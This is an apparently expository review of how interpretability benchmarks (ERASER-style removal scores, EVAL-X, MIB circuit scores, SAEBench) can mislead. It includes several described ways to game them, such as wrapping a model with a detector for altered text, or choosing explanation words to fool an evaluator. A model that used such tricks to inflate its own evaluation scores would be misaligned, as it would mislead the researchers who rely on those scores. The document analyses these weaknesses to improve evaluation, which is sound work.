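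Zhou and Shah expected that such explanations might exploit quirks of the model or do badly on other tests. They found no strong evidence that the explanations exploited quirks, and the explanations did well on average on several other scores and were competitive on tests with a known answer. They think this largely dispels the concern about Goodhart's law, so they ask why researchers who accept a score as the measure of quality don't simply search for the explanation that maximises it. For two simpler scores, they prove that an existing method already does so. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time, is optimal if the score depends only on the effects of removing single words. But such a score doesn't account for redundant words, as with "dull" and "clumsy", so an optimal explanation can still miss what the model relied on.

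### Curves and random baselines

Full removal curves would not have lowered the wrapped model's rank. If the detector recognises altered texts at every removal level, confidence falls to zero, the lowest possible value, at the first deletion and stays there. Such a sudden drop would be suspicious, particularly if deleting 1% of a long review were enough to cause it, but a reader could also attribute it to an excellent method applied to a text with a few decisive words.

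Hsia and colleagues trained and tested their detectors only at 10%. At other levels, a detector might miss some altered texts, which would leave an odd dip in the curve around 10%. A developer who knew the benchmark's five levels could avoid the dip by training for all of them. The other columns of the results board would not reveal the gaming either. On Movies, the accuracy measure stays at 92.4, and agreement with the human markings barely changes because the highlighted words are nearly always the same.

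A tester could expose the wrapper with a random baseline if removing random words from the same wrapped model's input made its confidence collapse just as removing the highlighted words did. But a detector trained on LIME's explanations might classify a text with random gaps as complete. Random removal would then have little effect, and LIME would look far better than it is. Hsia and colleagues' results for random words don't show whether this would happen, because they used a separate detector for those words.

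### Training on masked text

Even without a wrapper, a model's reaction to altered text can be arbitrary. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on single words. Testing a word's importance means replacing it with a mask symbol that the classifier has never seen. The classifier's response to the symbol, and therefore the measured importance of every word, depends on its random starting weights and other training choices. But readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data.

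Their remedy is to add a masked copy of each training text to the training data, with the same label as the original. Each copy keeps between 5 and 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and raised it by up to 22.9 points on randomly masked texts. Madsen and colleagues later used the same idea in their masked fine-tuning.

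The explanation scores changed much more than the accuracy. On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the explanation with the best comprehensiveness. The score was 55.8 points with ordinary models and 31.6 with models trained on masked copies. They conclude that the scores are easier to optimise when altered texts are unfamiliar to the model, because the search can then more easily find words whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1.

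The ranking of methods can change too. Anchors looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction. On SNLI, keeping only the words it chose lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 11.9 points, compared with 20.0 for LIME, so Anchors scored better. With models trained on masked copies, LIME scored better, losing 27.1 points compared with 31.0 for Anchors. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either comparison.

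Masked training makes the scores of an honestly built model more meaningful, but it does not by itself stop a developer from adding a wrapper after training. The wrapper's detector can still recognise altered texts such as "I this movie. The", however familiar the original model has become with them. The tester therefore has to train the model, or at least check that nothing has been added to the submitted one. Replacing words with plausible alternatives could also help, since Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail if the altered texts look natural. However, as with the husky and the snow, a plausible replacement may restore the evidence that was removed.

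### EVAL-X and explanations that encode the label

EVAL-X also involves training on masked inputs, but it trains a separate network. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues designed it in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) for systems in which one network, the selector, picks a few features and a second network predicts the label from them. The selected features are supposed to be a faithful explanation because the second network sees nothing else. But if the two networks train together, the selector can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of features.

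In L2X, a published method of this type, the second network reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from a single pixel per image. The pixel's position can serve as a code, with a different position for each digit, even though one pixel cannot show which digit someone wrote. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a system that trains both networks together and penalises each extra feature does best by selecting at most one. Retraining a network on the selected pixels, as in ROAR, would not reveal the problem because the new network could learn the code.

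The EVAL-X evaluator trains on inputs in which each feature is hidden with a probability of one half, regardless of the image. The pattern of hidden pixels then contains no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from the pixel values. The tester measures how often it predicts the right label from the explanations. Its accuracy was 11.4% on explanations from L2X, little better than guessing among ten digits, and 86.7% on those from REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method.

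REAL-X has an advantage on this test because it trains its second network the same way the evaluator is trained. Two radiologists provided better evidence by ranking explanations from four methods on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had 3.57.

L2X's training objective rewarded accurate predictions from few features, and L2X met it by encoding the prediction in its choice of features. No one designed it to do this, so the case is closer to causal Goodhart than to adversarial Goodhart. It is also stronger evidence than the ERASER wrapper that explanation scores can mislead in ordinary research.

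A selector can still leave an important feature out of its explanations with little effect on the evaluator's accuracy. In hospital data, a blood test for heart damage might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts death. A selector can use the blood test to choose between them, then omit the test from the explanation. Jethani and colleagues simulated data with one such deciding feature. In one dataset, REAL-X always included that feature and a comparison method included it only 27.2% of the time, but their EVAL-X accuracies were 79.3% and 78.7%.

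Hsia and colleagues evaded detection by EVAL-X with explanations that use nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. For each word in the training reviews, they calculated how much more common it is in one class than in the other. They then explained each new review by selecting its words most typical of the predicted label. They counted an explanation as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10 points below the classifier's 92.5%.

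| Words in the explanation (Movies) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

EVAL-X detects the explanations with one or five words and misses the longer ones. The result at ten words is close, since it is only 1.2 points above the cut-off and the five evaluators' accuracies had a spread of 5.4 points. The curve is more informative than a single pass or fail, but it would not show that the method is fake, because a genuine method might also need more than five words from a review of several hundred.

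Someone with access to the evaluator's weights can raise the score further by searching each review for a single word that makes the evaluator output the classifier's label. The evaluator's accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly. To do this without the weights, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitation evaluators and chose words by majority vote. The real evaluator's accuracy was 83.0% with 50 words, only half a point above the cut-off, and 91.0% with 100.

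Unlike L2X's pixel code, words typical of a label are real evidence for it. "Great" is more common in positive reviews, and EVAL-X correctly finds that it predicts them. The problem is that an explanation can show only the words that favor the predicted label. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "dull", and the explanation shows "great" if the classifier predicted "positive" and "dull" otherwise. The evaluator can then recover the prediction every time, even though neither word alone would justify such certainty and the classifier may have ignored both.

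*Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of this extra predictive power, based on conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if its choice of words still helps to predict the label once the words themselves are known. In one of the paper's experiments, explanations generated by a large language model encoded the label in this sense.

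Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X, like ROAR, tests a network other than the model that made the prediction, which would be a problem even if EVAL-X detected every code. They prefer to train the model itself on masked text and test how its output changes, but a developer who supplies that model can then wrap it.

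## Circuit scores in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A circuit is a set of model parts proposed as the mechanism behind one behaviour, whereas the explanations so far consisted of parts of the input, such as pixels or words. Mueller et al. (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to find out whether new methods for locating circuits improve on older ones. Researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how well the circuit performs alone. Repeating this for circuits of several sizes gives a curve of performance against size, and MIB turns such curves into two area scores.

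### Activation patching and the faithfulness ratio

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a much-studied behaviour of language models. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The model computes its answer using attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. Each component's output feeds into later components through connections called edges. A circuit for IOI is a subset of the edges.

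Activation patching isolates the circuit. The tester runs the model on a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink, and stores the model's internal activity. The tester then runs the original sentence but replaces the signal on every edge outside the circuit with the stored one, so only the circuit's edges can carry the information that the answer is "Mary". Other forms of ablation replace these signals with zeros or average activity.

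Let m measure how well the model does the task, for example by how much it scores "Mary" above "John". If C is the circuit, N the whole network, and ∅ the empty circuit, with every edge patched, the faithfulness ratio is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Suppose m is 3 for the whole network and −1 for the empty circuit. A circuit with an m of 2 then has f = 3/4, so it recovers three quarters of the difference between the two. The ratio can also exceed 1, because some components lower the score of the right answer, as certain attention heads do for the correct name in IOI. A circuit that leaves out those heads might reach an m of 5, which gives f = 1.5.

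### Two scores for two meanings of faithfulness

Whether an f of 1.5 is better than an f of 1 depends on the purpose of the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues explain on the benchmark's project page, *MIB*, that researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses. Some want the part of the network responsible for doing the task well, so a higher f is better. Others want the smallest part that reproduces the network's behaviour, including its failures, so f should be exactly 1.

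MIB therefore has a score for each purpose. Let k be the share of edges in the circuit and f(k) the faithfulness of the circuit of that size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk,

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. Higher is better for CPR, and zero is the best possible CMD.

Suppose a method finds circuits with f = 1.5 at half of the sizes and 0.5 at the other half. The CPR is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for circuits that match the network at every size. The CMD is 0.5, compared with zero for a perfect match, because it uses absolute values, so the two errors don't cancel. But CMD does not show the direction of the errors. It would also be 0.5 if f were 1.5 at every size or 0.5 at every size, although the circuits would be much better at the task in the first case.

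For a single family of circuits, the two scores together would reveal more than either does alone. Where f is at most 1, f + |1 − f| is 1. Where f is larger, the sum is 1 + 2(f − 1). Therefore

CPR + CMD = 1 + 2 × (area of the curve above 1).

In the example, the sum is 1.5, so the area above 1 is 0.25. Readers can't apply this calculation to MIB's published scores because CPR and CMD usually describe different circuits. An attribution method gives each edge a positive or negative score for its effect on the task. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues build circuits from the edges with the highest signed scores, so harmful edges are added last. For CMD, they rank edges by absolute score, because an edge that lowers performance is also part of the network's behaviour.

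### The weight of each circuit size

MIB measures f at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. Half of them are at 2% or below, so the curve shows small circuits in detail. However, the trapezoidal rule gives these small sizes little weight in the area under the curve, because they are very close together on a linear axis. The table compares the weights that follow from the paper's definition with those for a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling of the size has the same width.

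| Share of edges | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, linear axis (%) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Weight, logarithmic axis (%) | 5.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 5.0 |

On the linear axis, the three largest sizes have 85% of the weight, and the four sizes up to 1% have 1.4% in total. The largest "circuit" is the whole network, so its f is always 1, and developers submit only the other nine. The whole network adds 0.25 to every method's CPR and nothing to any method's CMD, so it can't separate one method from another. The circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges have 80% of the remaining weight.

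The results for random circuits fit the linear weights. A random selection of edges is close to useless until it contains nearly every edge, so f should be about 0 at the first nine sizes and 1 at the last. With linear weights, this gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the values Mueller and colleagues report. On a logarithmic axis, the CPR would be only 0.05.

These weights matter because people usually look for circuits to understand them, and half of a network's connections are not much easier to understand than all of them. Suppose method A's circuits match the network exactly from 0.1% of the edges up to 10%, but overshoot slightly, at f = 1.2, with 20% and 50%. Method B's circuits do nothing up to 5% and match the network from 10% onwards. A's CMD is 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.12 and B's is 0.074, so B wins with the lower score, although it needs a hundred times as many edges as A to get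 a working circuit. With logarithmic weights, A would win, scoring 0.05 to B's 0.62.

A logarithmic score would be easy to compute. The area function in AutoCircuit, a software library for finding circuits, already has an option for it (auto_circuit, *Area under curve*). The score still wouldn't be neutral, because it would depend heavily on the smallest circuit size measured. If MIB also measured circuits with 0.01% of the edges, sizes below 0.1% would take up a quarter of the logarithmic axis but almost none of a linear one.

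### Main results and the InterpBench check

The circuit part of MIB covers indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions (MCQA), and science questions from the easy and challenging parts of the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1. A second part of the benchmark tests methods for finding individual variables in a network's activity, including sparse autoencoders.

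Measuring the importance of every edge by patching takes a separate run of the model for each one. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from gradients. It multiplies the change in a component's activity between the original and counterfactual inputs by the gradient of m with respect to that activity. A more accurate version uses integrated gradients, with the counterfactual input as the reference. For edges, the two versions are called edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG.

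Mueller and colleagues found that adding integrated gradients improved attribution patching, and that the combination beat most other methods. Circuits made of individual edges did better than those made of whole components. Replacing activations with those from counterfactual inputs worked better than other common replacements. UGS, which uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep, also performed well.

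CPR and CMD don't always rank the methods in the same order. With Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, for example, some methods that select whole components swap ranks between the two scores. Someone who wants a circuit that does the task well would then choose a different method from someone who wants one that reproduces the model's mistakes. Averaging the two scores into one would hide this useful disagreement.

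Neither score compares a circuit with a known mechanism, since nobody knows the full mechanism in a model such as Llama. Mueller and colleagues also note that the lower and upper limits of f are unclear. They therefore added a model from InterpBench, a collection of small networks trained to contain a specified circuit. For this model, MIB reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

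AUROC is also an area under a curve, but it measures agreement with a known circuit, so it can reveal when a method gets a good f with the wrong edges. The result is hard to apply to ordinary language models, because a network trained to implement a chosen circuit may have a much tidier mechanism than one that learned from text.

Mueller and colleagues also report results on MIB's private test set. Developers can't tune their methods on this set, and this protects against regressional Goodhart effects, but not against flaws in the score that are the same on every set of examples, such as the small weight given to small circuits.

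### Different edge selections for CPR and CMD

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a shared task in which teams tried to improve on MIB's results. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) kept the EAP-IG scores and changed the method for selecting edges. The standard greedy method starts at the model's output and works backwards, adding the highest-ranked edges that connect to the circuit so far.

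One of their changes uses bootstrapping to find edges with stable scores. They drew ten random resamples of the training examples and computed the edges' attribution scores on each. With GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of the edges had positive scores in some resamples and negative scores in others. They keep an edge only if its average score is clearly above or below zero. The table shows the effect of this change alone on the validation examples, which developers use for tuning.

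| Task and model | CPR, greedy | CPR, stable edges | CMD, greedy | CMD, stable edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

Stable edges improve CPR in all six cases but make CMD worse in four. On IOI with Qwen-2.5, they make CMD eleven times as large. Gemma-2's CPR of 5.44 includes 0.25 from the full network. The nine smaller circuits therefore have a weighted average f of nearly 7, which means they favour the right name far more strongly than the network does. Circuits built from the same attributions by size instead of sign nearly match the network, with a CMD of 0.056.

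The other two changes affect how the team selects from the remaining edges. Ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores can include too many harmful ones, so the team reserved a share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores. They also replaced the greedy procedure with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the largest total score.

The second change, integer programming, is a small test of the attributions. It raised the total attribution score well above that of the greedy circuits but barely improved faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the attributions don't fully match the true importance of the edges. The total score is a proxy for faithfulness, which is itself a proxy for having found the mechanism.

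Nikankin and colleagues then used the validation examples to choose a combination for each MIB score. They chose stable edges and integer programming for CPR, and integer programming and the reserved share for CMD, tuning the share for each model and task. This is a legitimate response to a benchmark with two goals, but the two published scores come from different methods.

They report improvements in almost all cases. On the public test examples, each combination beat the greedy procedure in four of the six cases. For CMD, the losses were larger than the gains, so the average over the six cases worsened slightly, from 0.075 to 0.077, even though the new selection won more cases than it lost.

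The gains in CPR were also much smaller on the test examples than on the validation examples:

| Gain in CPR over greedy selection | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Gemma-2 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Gemma-2 | ARC easy, Gemma-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.247 | 0.334 | 0.000 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.088 | 0.147 |
| Public test | 0.016 | 0.243 | −0.164 | 0.031 | 0.038 | −0.019 | 0.024 |

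The gain shrank in every case, on average to about a sixth of its original size. Regressional Goodhart predicts this shrinkage when developers choose the best of several combinations by validation score. Six cases are too few to be sure that selection explains all of the shrinkage, because the two sets of examples may also differ. But the comparison shows why a benchmark needs test examples that nobody has used for tuning, whether or not the score itself is good.

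### RelP and circuits of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) changed the attributions and kept a greedy selection. Its method, RelP, multiplies the change in activity by a gradient, as attribution patching does, but takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model. For a given input, the copy holds some quantities constant, such as the attention weights and the factors that rescale activity between layers. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, so that the total credit for the output stays the same from layer to layer.

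The simplified copy produces the same output as the model, and only its gradients differ. Arora and colleagues use the copy to choose the circuit's components and then test the circuit in the original model, so the simplification can't raise the score directly. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients uses ten. They report that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB.

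Their main experiments use a different benchmark, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons (less than 0.05%) were enough for nearly perfect results. MIB counts edges between larger components, so the percentages are hard to compare, but a circuit this small would fall at the far left of the curve, which has almost no weight in MIB's area score.

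Arora and colleagues also plot a completeness curve. They ablate the circuit instead of everything else and compute the same ratio for what remains. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the network should be unable to do the task without it. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for choosing the verb, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them can have a faithfulness of 1, just as "dull" alone was enough for the film-review classifier. But the other mechanism still works after the circuit is ablated, so completeness is also close to 1. CPR and CMD use only the faithfulness curve, so they would not reveal the omitted mechanism.

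Each point on that curve is also an average. In Arora and colleagues' formula, the tester averages m over all test inputs before dividing. If the whole network has an m of 3 on every sentence and the empty circuit has 0, a circuit with 6 on half the sentences and 0 on the other half has f = 1, even though its m is off by 3 on every sentence. CMD takes the absolute value of 1 − f, which can't reveal these errors because the averaging has already cancelled them.

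### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

The height of the curve also depends on how the tester disables the rest of the network. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a part of the network whose activity is the same non-zero number for every input in the task. If a circuit leaves this part out, replacing the part's activity with zero can ruin the result, while replacing it with activity from another input changes nothing. The same circuit can therefore score very badly with one replacement and very well with the other. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined three published circuits and found that two, including the one for IOI, were much less faithful under a more precise test than originally reported.

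In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether such problems can put two circuits in the wrong order. They compared only circuits of equal size, so each comparison concerns a single point on the horizontal axis. Their main faithfulness score, computed on 100 prompts, uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the whole model's. On another 100 prompts, they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activity from other prompts (resampling) and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model. For one task, comparing years, they counted valid answers instead. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on this second measure.

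They ran four methods for finding circuits, with 30 random seeds each, on four tasks with previously studied circuits. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which prunes edges using activation patching) and Edge-SP (which learns which edges to keep). The table shows the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in agreement in brackets, for three ways of computing the faithfulness score.

| Method that found the circuits | Resampling | Average activity | Zeros |
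|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resampling, the score ranks the wrong circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, though the resulting loss in agreement is usually small. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so when each prompt has one answer to score, one percentage point of agreement is three answers out of 300. Some of these errors therefore probably result from chance differences between the two sets of prompts. Others may occur because the two measures differ. If the model gives "Mary" a 51% probability and the alternative 49%, a tiny shift changes the answer, while a much larger shift from 95 to 70% does not.

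The columns for average activity and zeros need more caution, because the agreement measure always uses resampling, which substitutes signals from other prompts. A circuit can do well with zeros and badly with resampling, and it isn't obvious which result should count. The first column avoids this problem.

Geng and colleagues also tried two other scores, one based on the difference in logits (the model's raw output scores) between right and wrong answers, and the other on the difference in probabilities. Under resampling, the logit score misranked 16.4% of the pairs across the four methods, the probability score 17.6%, and the KL score 18.0%. The logit result is the most relevant to MIB because, if m is the logit difference, f subtracts the same constant from every circuit's m and divides by another, so it ranks circuits of equal size in the same order as m.

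Using all three scores together would prevent some errors, but not all. Across all kinds of replacement, all three favored the wrong circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). The loss was at least five points in 144 of these, or 0.9% of all comparisons. Serious errors that all three scores miss are therefore uncommon among the circuits these methods find.

Both circuits in a pair have the same size, so MIB's size weights can't cause these errors and better weights can't fix them. The individual measurements are wrong, as with the random rectangles in ROAR, so publishing the whole curve would not reveal the errors.

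### Misranking without a search

To test whether methods that search for a high score cause the misranking, the researchers made new circuits by swapping random edges in and out of the previously studied ones, without looking at any score. Under resampling, 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs were still misranked on the four tasks. Nobody had optimised these circuits, so this part of the misranking is not a Goodhart effect.

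The circuits from search methods may have higher rates simply because they are mostly closer to each other in quality, and close pairs are easier to put in the wrong order. The average loss per misranked pair is also mostly smaller than with the random swaps, as expected if the pairs are closer. This is a simpler explanation than optimisation making the problem worse.

The most serious errors occurred when the replacement values were zeros. On one InterpBench task, where the mechanism is known, scoring with zeros misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and altered versions of it. The higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 61 points less often on average, which is too large a loss to come from a few borderline answers. Scoring with resampling misranked only 1.1% of the same comparisons, with an average loss of less than a tenth of a point, so nearly all of the error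 on this network came from the choice of replacement.

### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network. When the tester replaces these signals, the components compute under unusual conditions, and one circuit's performance may degrade less than another's for reasons unrelated to how the intact model works.

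To test the explanation, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model while leaving both circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 combinations of signals, each restoring between 5% and 80% of the available groups of connections. They counted a pair as a success only if a combination that corrected its ranking on the first set of prompts also did so on the second.

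This corrected 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, which typically meant one group with 17 connections. A ranking can therefore depend on a very small part of the surrounding network. Even signals from real sentences can disrupt a circuit if they come from the wrong sentence.

The 96 corrections are evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking, but they don't mean that context distortion explains 96% of all misrankings, because the researchers selected the pairs and had up to 50 chances to correct each one. Two circuits can be ranked in only two orders, so some restorations might reverse the ranking by disturbing a close comparison. The check on new prompts reduces this concern, and it filtered out some apparent successes. At the 5% level, 72 pairs had a correction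 on the first prompts and 60 kept it on the second. Knowing how often the same search can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one would also help. If that were just as easy, the corrections would show only that rankings are sensitive to context, not that the intact signals favour the better circuit.

Restoration is also unsuitable as a new benchmark score. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself. With enough restored signals, even a poor circuit would score well because the rest of the network would be doing the computation.

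The agreement measure also has limits. A circuit can give the same answers as the model by a different route, so the circuit that agrees more often in a pair may still be the wrong mechanism. The measure also runs each circuit with replaced signals, so it is subject to the distortion it is supposed to reveal. Geng and colleagues support it by showing that the ten known InterpBench circuits agree with their models on 97 to 100% of answers, and that agreement generally falls as they swap more edges. The published IOI circuit reaches 99%. But the published circuit for completing Python documentation agrees with its model on only 34% of answers, and three of the four search methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average. For that task, we can't tell from the measure whether the searches found a better mechanism or the test disrupts the published circuit more than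 the others.

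## Sparse autoencoder scores in SAEBench

The circuits in MIB consist of parts that a network already has, such as attention heads and MLP layers. These circuits can be hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) re-express a network's activity in new units, and researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept. The benchmark SAEBench scores SAEs on eight metrics, which its designers decided not to combine. Some are still single points on a curve, and one averages two parts that move in opposite directions.

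### Reconstruction and sparsity

When a language model processes a token, its activity at one layer is a list x of n numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, x is the sum of a few directions from a set much larger than n, and each direction represents one feature, such as "this text is French". An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns x into a longer list z whose entries, called latents, are nearly all zero. Its decoder has a direction dⱼ for each latent and rebuilds the activity as

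x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + b,

where b is constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the most active latents. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per token. The loss doesn't refer to the model's true features, because nobody knows what they are.

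To test a new SAE design, developers usually train several SAEs with different L0 values and plot reconstruction quality against L0. One measure of quality is the loss recovered,

(H* − H₀)/(H − H₀),

where H is the model's error in predicting the next token, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activity, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace it. If the three errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 12, the SAE recovers 0.96. The plot gives a frontier instead of a ranking. An SAE that recovers 0.96 with 40 active latents is neither better nor worse than one that recovers 0.98 with 100, until someone decides how much an extra active latent costs.

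*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven designs across a range of L0 values. Below an L0 of 100, the designs were clearly separated, with BatchTopK first and the original ReLU design last. Between 100 and 500, most were about equal. A comparison at a single L0 could therefore make the choice of design look important or irrelevant, depending on the L0 chosen.

Even the whole frontier can be misleading, because reconstruction is only a proxy for finding the true features. An SAE with unlimited latents could use a different one for every input and reconstruct each input perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would explain nothing. A more realistic problem is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can activate one fewer latent for pigs by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead of "pig" and "mammal". This makes the SAE sparser but harder to interpret.

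In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also recover the features behind them. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. All four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

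*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies like "pig" and "mammal". Of the five designs tested, Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but was poor at recovering features. Matryoshka recovered features well but had poor reconstruction. It trains nested groups of latents so that the first ones learn general concepts.

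Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what is still unexplained. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of features got worse. They infer that it uses accidental overlaps between directions. This is a Goodhart effect, and the causal variant fits best, because training rewards reconstruction and the more flexible encoder improved it without recovering the features.

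### Eight metrics without a total

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight metrics:

| Metric | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it is active |
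| Sparse probing | How well a classifier recognises a concept from one or a few latents |
| Feature absorption | How often other latents take over part of a latent's concept |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents cures a classifier of a bias |
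| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a concept's latents harms only the classifier for that concept |

SAEBench argues that a combined score "would require arbitrary weighting choices" because its metrics have different scales and noise levels and matter to different users. The results support this, because they contain trade-offs that a total would have hidden. On Gemma-2-2B, the focus of the analysis, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual sparsity levels but were behind TopK and BatchTopK on loss recovered. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but made absorption worse and lowered SCR for most designs. The best L0 also depended on the metric. TPP and RAVEL scores were best at values above 400, while automated interpretability was often best at low values.

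Some aggregation remains within the metrics. For unlearning, the tester tries 16 combinations of settings and reports the one that removes the most biology knowledge while keeping 99% accuracy on other subjects. The best of 16 noisy results looks better on average than it really is, a small-scale case of regressional Goodhart.

### The number of removed latents

SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, the tester trains it to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns to rely partly on gender. The tester then sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

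SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased)/(A_unbiased − A_biased),

where A_unbiased is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, removal raises this to 74%, and the unbiased classifier reaches 95%, then SCR is 14/35 = 0.4.

TPP uses one classifier per class, such as a profession. The tester removes the N latents most relevant to one class, then subtracts the average drop in the other classifiers' accuracy from the drop in accuracy of the classifier for that class.

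If N, the number of latents removed, is too small, some of the concept remains, and if it is too large, other information is lost too. Each metric therefore varies with N, and a published score gives its value at only one N. Karvonen and colleagues tested values from 5 to 500 and used 20 for their main results because it is a practical number for a person to inspect. The ranking of designs stayed much the same from 5 to 50 but did not hold at 500.

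David Chanin, who also contributed to SAEBench, later audited the suite. Two public SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, had these average SCR scores in Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*:

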